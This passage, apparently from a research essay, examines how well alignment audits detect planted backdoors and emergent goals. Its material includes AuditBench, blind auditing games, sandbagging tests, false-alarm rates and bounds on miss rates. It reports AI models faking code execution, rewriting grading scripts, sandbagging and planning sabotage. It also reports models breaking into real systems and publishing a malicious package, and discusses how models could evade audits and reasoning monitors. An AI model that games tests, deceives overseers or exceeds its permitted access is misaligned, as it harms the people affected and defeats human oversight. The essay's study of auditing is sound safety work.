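Some methods seem to keep working when the behaviour is planted in a different way. Kane and colleagues fine-tune a small share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model will pick up the behaviour faster if it already has a hidden form of it. This distinguished planted models from clean ones, both for their own models and for the seven AuditBench models that had passed their check. It also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. One model from Alibaba's Qwen family sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When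 the researchers trained 5% of the adjustable weights on examples of this, the model reached 64% of the level it reached with full training. It reached 0% when the examples were of lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs, which an extensive earlier search had not found in this model.

The method works only if the auditor suspects the right behaviour, or at least a closely related one. The best share of weights to train also varied between models, from 3% to 25%, and training too few or too many hid the difference. An auditor with a new model wouldn't know which share to use.

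Nobody knows which planting method most resembles the way an emergent goal would arise. The OpenAI model that rewrote its grading scripts learned to do so through reinforcement learning, and neither AuditBench nor the Lottery planted any behaviour that way. Szablewski and colleagues say that behaviours learned this way might leave a different kind of signature, and they expect that the earlier in training a model acquires a behaviour, the harder it will be to detect.

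## What would make a success informative

A pass on a planted-backdoor test is more informative when fewer of the methods that can't find emergent goals pass it. Suppose 80% of the methods that work on emergent goals pass a redesigned test, along with 20% of those that don't. A pass then multiplies the odds that a method works by four, raising a prior of 0.20 to 0.50, whereas a pass on the crude test raised the same prior only to 0.25. A failure on the redesigned test lowers the prior from 0.20 to 0.06, so both results are informative.

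The improvement has to come mainly from failing more of the specialised methods, which find planted behaviour but not emergent goals. In the earlier illustration, they passed the crude test as often as working methods did. If the new test failed every useless method but just as many specialised methods passed, a pass would still raise the probability that a method works only to 0.27. To cut the combined pass rate of specialised and useless methods from 70% to 20%, the new test might lower the specialised methods' rate from 95% to 25% and the useless methods' rate from 20% to 10%. Making the test harder for all methods doesn't help much, because if the working methods' pass rate also fell to 30%, a pass would raise the probability only to 0.27.

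Researchers therefore have to work out which shortcuts let a specialised method pass, and design the test so that those shortcuts stop working.

### Auditors who don't know the answer

An auditor who knows what the researchers planted can keep adjusting a method until it gives the right answer, perhaps without realizing it. Blinding the auditor prevents this.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential blind audit in 2025. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, partly on synthetic documents, to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Sheshadri and colleagues later adapted the synthetic-document technique for AuditBench. Anthropic has since described the training as heavy-handed. Even so, the model readily revealed its objective, and the researchers needed further intensive training to stop it from doing so.

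Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The team that failed had less access to the model than the others and didn't have the training data.

Three teams succeeded, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky auditor. But all four teams examined the same model, so the result covers only one planted case. The team that failed didn't have access to the training data. If the other three relied on that data, their success might not carry over to an emergent goal, whose training data may contain nothing so revealing. Only one team worked without the data, which is too few to tell how much it mattered.

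Results are much weaker evidence when researchers get them after learning the answer. Anthropic's researchers found an internal feature related to exploiting reward-model biases in the open-source replication of the model that Anthropic released. They hadn't run an auditing game on the replication, so they couldn't say whether this feature would have helped a blind team. In Taylor and colleagues' game about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, several methods looked promising once the researchers knew which models were underperforming, but they don't regard this as strong evidence that the auditors could have won.

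Blinded tests are also hard to repeat with people, who can't play a game again once they know the answer. AuditBench avoids this problem by using an AI investigator that starts afresh each time. The investigator isn't told what the researchers planted, but it is told that every target has a planted behaviour, and it can make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones.

### Clean models

An auditor who suspects every model will never miss a planted backdoor. The only way to expose this is to include clean models and count the false alarms. Marks and colleagues had no clean models in their game, but Taylor and colleagues gave their auditors three benign models and two that sandbagged. To win under rules set beforehand, the auditors had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model at most 50%, and a referee had to find their evidence clear.

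In the first round, the auditors had 160 person-hours and couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They gave all three benign models a probability of sandbagging above 90%, and they named Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, as the only model fit to deploy. In the second round, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They caught Cedar and cleared one benign model, but they changed their minds about Oak, the sandbagging model they had caught before, and finished with two of the five correct.

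In the first round, the auditors flagged one of the two sandbagging models, Oak, and all three benign models, so a flag gave no reason to suspect a model. Without the benign models, the round would have looked like a partial success. Five models are too few to estimate rates, but enough to show that catching Oak was little evidence that the auditors could detect sandbagging.

The auditors were also partly wrong about Oak. They were most confident, at 92%, that it was underperforming on a set of reasoning tasks, but it wasn't. It was underperforming on the hacking exercises, which they had given only a 75% chance. This would still be a full success on a test that scores only the verdict on each model, so auditors should also have to say what the model is doing and where.

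Clean models need to be as odd as the planted ones. Taylor and colleagues trained two of their benign models to have harmless habits, such as switching languages while reasoning or overusing double negatives. Oak, a planted model, used double negatives too, so the auditors couldn't succeed just by noticing that a model had been fine-tuned or by treating a strange habit as a sign that a model was clean.

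Anthropic's test with three overt saboteurs shows why the controls should include benign fine-tuned models. If Treutlein and colleagues had used a released model as the only control, their auditing agent would have caught all three saboteurs without human help. But it could have done so by detecting the side effects of fine-tuning, which the two benign models also had.

False alarms matter even more outside a test, where emergent goals may be rare. Suppose one model in 100 has an emergent goal, and a method flags 90% of those models and 10% of the rest. Only about 8% of the flagged models would have an emergent goal.

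The two games removed different shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Marks and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a known behaviour | Removed | Partly removed, because auditors knew to look for sandbagging but not in which models or tasks |
| Suspecting every model | Remained | Removed |
| Reading traces of the planting | Remained | Partly removed, because two benign models also had fine-tuning |
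| Relying on the behaviour being artificial | Remained | Remained |

### Planting methods the tool has never met

Developers usually improve a detection tool by trying it on models with planted backdoors, so the tool can become good at detecting the traces of one planting method. To check for this, researchers can hold back a different planting method and test the finished tool on it.

Sheshadri and colleagues did part of this. They tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 AuditBench models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours. Imitating rewritten answers had taught all 12 not to confess, and none had been trained with KTO, which also penalises confessions. The tuning may therefore have fitted the tools to models trained by imitation, which could explain why white-box tools helped on document-trained models that had learned by imitation but not on those trained with KTO.

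However, KTO also made the models more secretive, which could have lowered the scores by itself. Researchers could separate the two explanations by tuning a second version of each tool on KTO models alone and checking whether the pattern reverses.

Ideally, a separate team would plant the held-out behaviours by a method the tool's developers hadn't used. If the developers instead tuned the tool on some document-trained models and tested it on others, they would learn only whether it can find new behaviours that come with familiar traces. *Three types of model organism* suggests building the same kind of model through several independent training pipelines, because a result that holds across all of them is less likely to come from a quirk of one.

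The planted models can also be built without training them against the detector. Taylor and colleagues let the team that built the models train them against black-box monitors, but not against white-box detectors. Their results for probes therefore apply to a developer who keeps probes out of training, but not to one who rewards a model for satisfying a probe, since the model might then learn to evade it.

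### From crude planting towards ordinary training

If a method relies on artefacts left by planting, its detection rate should fall as those artefacts weaken. Researchers can test for this with a series of models that starts with crude planting and moves step by step towards ordinary training.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe models that could form part of such a series. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Models trained only on insecure code also give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When insecure code made up 90% of the data or less, GPT-4o gave such answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time.

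But the misalignment had only become harder to see. When a system prompt asked GPT-4o to format its answers as Python strings, as if it were writing code, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned after training on a mixture containing 20% insecure code, and 25.0% after training on one containing 90%. Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment under this prompt. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations could also still misbehave when given coding cues.

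These models are useful because they fall between planted and emergent cases. The researchers chose the harmful data, but no training example showed the wider misbehaviour, which the models generalised from the code. Thinning out the harmful data doesn't always weaken the behaviour. On some questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers most often at intermediate mixtures. Researchers who build a graded series should therefore measure the expression rate at every step and match it where they can, as the Lottery did.

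Suppose one method finds 95%, 90% and 88% of the behaviours at three successive steps, and another finds 95%, 60% and 25%. Both would pass a test that required an average of 50%. But the second method's rate drops by 35 percentage points at each step and could reach zero before the series gets to ordinary training, so passing the test should add little confidence in it. The first method's results are far more encouraging, though researchers would still have to assume that its rate stays high beyond the last step.

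The realistic end of the series is hard to build. Anthropic has tested its automated audit on four variants of Claude Sonnet 4 that its researchers made misaligned through realistic changes to the company's normal training. The audit rated all four as less aligned than comparable baseline models. In a brief review, a human also found highly concerning deception in all four and less serious problems in the baselines.

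However, Anthropic describes the model from this line of work as having a general tendency to misbehave rather than a coherent goal. It has found that small changes to its normal training don't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. That is reassuring about the training, but it makes testing harder, because researchers can give a model a coherent, well-hidden goal by heavy-handed means but can't easily do so by fairly realistic ones.

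### Testing why a method works

Researchers can also investigate a pass with an ablation, which means removing something the method may have relied on and running the method again. If it now fails, they have found what it was using and can ask whether an emergent goal would provide the same thing.

In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, some of the evidence against the saboteurs came from giving a model the start of a statement to complete and from reading its private reasoning. One saboteur, given the opening "The next time I'm deployed," continued with "I plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors." The auditor hadn't found this example during the game, but had found other incriminating statements.

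Such confessions might be easier to obtain from models made the way these saboteurs were, as the researchers acknowledge. They had instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic, then trained the saboteurs on its answers with the instructions removed. They think the audit would probably have succeeded without the confessions, because the auditor also found every saboteur openly sabotaging its work. That is plausible, but a second blind auditor could test it directly by trying to classify the five models from the same transcripts with the private reasoning and confessions removed.

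Another AuditBench case needs the same kind of check. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in only one of 16 runs when it could only talk to the model, but in eight of 16 when it also had sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into interpretable features. The features pointed to AI governance, so the investigator could ask about that topic.

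The model had learned its behaviour from documents that described it, which might be why the topic was so prominent, so this result may be weaker evidence for reading activations than it appears. Two black-box tools also did better, with 15 successes each, and sparse autoencoders helped little across the whole suite. To find out what the tool was detecting, researchers could plant the same behaviour without the documents, match the expression rate and repeat the 16 runs.

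White-box methods need one further control: another model that sees only the target models' outputs on the detector's prompts and tries to identify which targets have planted backdoors. If this model does as well as the detector, the detector may be responding to misbehaviour visible in the outputs. The detector's success would then be weak evidence that it can detect a problem in a model that behaves well while auditors are watching.

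### Behaviour that nobody planted

Behaviour that nobody planted has no planting artefacts, so detecting it is the most direct test. But it is hard to know whether the behaviour is there. The evidence for it has to be independent of the method being tested, or the method's false positives will count as successes.

Real incidents can supply such evidence. Anthropic has investigated four in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

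The model's actions are clear from the record, but its motives were harder to establish. In July 2026, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, which they often stated in their written reasoning. The company later reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real, and the model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. A detector that flagged the model's stated belief as insincere would have looked wrong in July and more plausible later, so researchers shouldn't score a method against an explanation they haven't tested.

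The incidents also tested Anthropic's audits. The company says its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe, although it had reported milder forms of the same behaviour. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Anthropic later tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the cybersecurity classifiers for one of its released models would have blocked all three. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Tests on planted saboteurs that write down their plans to cause harm would be unlikely to reveal this weakness.

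Even these cases are an imperfect guide to hidden goals. Anthropic found no sign that the models had aims beyond their assigned tasks or tried to conceal what they had done. Researchers can also confirm an unplanted behaviour only if it leaves evidence, and the best-hidden goals might leave none. A method could therefore find every confirmed case and still miss such goals, although missing the confirmed cases would be strong evidence against it.

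### What a perfect score can show

However well researchers design a test, the number of cases limits what it can show. Suppose a method misses a fraction m of all behaviours planted in a certain way. If the test cases are independent, the chance that the method finds all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

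If the true miss rate were any higher, a perfect score would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

| Independent cases, all found | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 56 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The human auditor who caught all three of Anthropic's saboteur models could therefore still miss up to 63% of similar models. The auditor also cleared both benign models, but by the same formula could wrongly flag up to 78% of models like them. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that one team of auditors and ten models, including those in their practice game, are too few to support any statistical guarantee.

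If a method found the planted behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models, the upper bound on its miss rate would depend on how independent the 56 results were. The models share 14 behaviours, four models to each, and a method that recognises a behaviour in one model is more likely to recognise it in the other three. The bound would be about 5% if all 56 results were independent, and 19% if the four models with the same behaviour always gave the same result, since there would then be only 14 independent cases. A standard correction for grouped data divides 56 by 1 + 3r, where r is the correlation between results for models with the same behaviour. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives the equivalent of about 22 independent cases and a bound of about 13%.

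Even 14 may be too high, because one team planted all the behaviours and the main results come from a single original model. Running the investigator 16 times on each model gives a better estimate of how reliably it succeeds on that model, but doesn't add cases or provide evidence about models outside the suite.

A single miss makes a large difference in a small test. If a method finds 13 of 14 behaviours instead of all 14, the upper bound on its miss rate rises from 19% to about 30%.

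These bounds also assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases people care about. At best, AuditBench's behaviours represent other behaviours planted in the same ways. Testing 299 of them could show that a method misses fewer than 1% of such behaviours, but the method might still miss every emergent goal. Researchers need the other design features to reduce that uncertainty, because a larger sample can't.

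### What Anthropic concluded from its own tests

Anthropic has used models with planted behaviors to judge how far it can trust its audits of new models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, describes four earlier exercises of this kind and a new one. Three of the earlier exercises were the game that Marks and colleagues ran, the test with three overt saboteurs, and the test with four variants of Claude Sonnet 4. In the remaining earlier exercise, researchers used written instructions to give an older Claude model ten quirks, and the automated audit identified seven.

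Audits caught 15 of the 18 planted cases in the earlier exercises. Anthropic says that auditing succeeded in all of these exercises, which is true only if seven out of ten counts as a success. One of the three misses was a model whose underperformance at research looked like ordinary weakness, and Anthropic acknowledges that this miss is relevant to the risks it was assessing.

The audit failed in the new exercise, in which researchers had trained a model to insert flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. Anthropic concluded that its audits may miss behaviour that rarely or never appears during the audit or early internal use. It had described a similar limitation before reporting this failure, in a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which said it expected backdoors from poisoned data to be especially hard to catch. Anthropic's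 other safeguards worked in the exercise. Its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour, and its screening tools detected the data used to train it.

Anthropic distinguishes this kind of context-dependent misalignment from coherent misalignment, in which a single misaligned agent drives most of the model's behavior. It considers its audits better evidence against coherent misalignment, because auditors have more chances to notice a model that is misaligned in many situations. In the February report, it ruled out dangerous coherent goals with "high but not perfect confidence".

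Under this reasoning, a narrow backdoor is harder to find than the goal that worries people most, which reverses the order of difficulty. That holds only if a coherently misaligned model would reveal its misalignment. Anthropic accepts that such a model might be careful and covert, so it also tests how well its models keep secrets. On that basis, it was moderately confident that Mythos Preview couldn't hide a coherent goal from the audit.

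Of the planted models in these major exercises, only the one in Marks and colleagues' game had been extensively optimised to make its misalignment hard to discover. That model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, which is much less capable than Mythos Preview, so success on it is weak evidence that an audit would catch a far more capable model with an equally well-hidden goal.

The distinction is also open to dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, points out that the context that triggers misbehaviour could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model could have a stable, coherent goal and still look harmless throughout an audit. Anthropic's main protection against this is to monitor real work inside the company, which doesn't depend on whether a model can recognise a test. Monitoring helps only if the model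 misbehaves during that work and the monitors notice.

### Wording an auditor could defend

After a pass, an auditor should report the result on planted behaviour separately from any judgment about emergent goals. For an imaginary test with 14 independent planted cases and 20 clean models, a defensible statement might be:

Auditors who did not know which models had planted behaviours found all 14 and raised a false alarm on one of 20 clean models. For behaviours planted in these ways, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 19%. The result held for a planting method that the tool's developers had never used. The test included no goals that arose in ordinary training, but we judge that passing it raises the probability that the method can find such goals from 0.20 to about 0.50. This is based on our own estimates of how often methods that can and cannot find them would pass.

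If the auditor then examines a new model and finds nothing, the auditor should report that the method found no hidden goal, not that the model has none. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has an emergent goal. Suppose also that a working method would find such a goal 90% of the time, a non-working one would never find it, and neither raises false alarms. If the method has a 0.50 probability of working, finding nothing lowers the chance of a goal from 10% to about 6%. Before the method passed its test, when its probability of working was 0.20, finding nothing would have lowered the chance of a goal only to about 8%.

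After a failure, the statement should give the reason for the misses, because that determines whether they count against the method's use on emergent goals:

> The method missed six of 14 planted behaviours. We confirmed that all 14 models showed their behaviours reliably, and that our implementation worked on a case where it should. The misses occurred in models trained on varied data, which left weaker traces. Emergent goals would probably leave weak traces too, so a "nothing found" result from this method should not be used to support a claim that a model is safe.

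Sometimes a method fails the test for a reason that won't apply to emergent goals. If a deception probe missed only models that were reacting to a trigger word without deceiving anyone, the auditor could say that the probe's performance on strategic deception is still unknown. Before running the test, auditors should write down which failures they would excuse, because planted models always differ from emergent cases in some way that could serve as an excuse afterwards.
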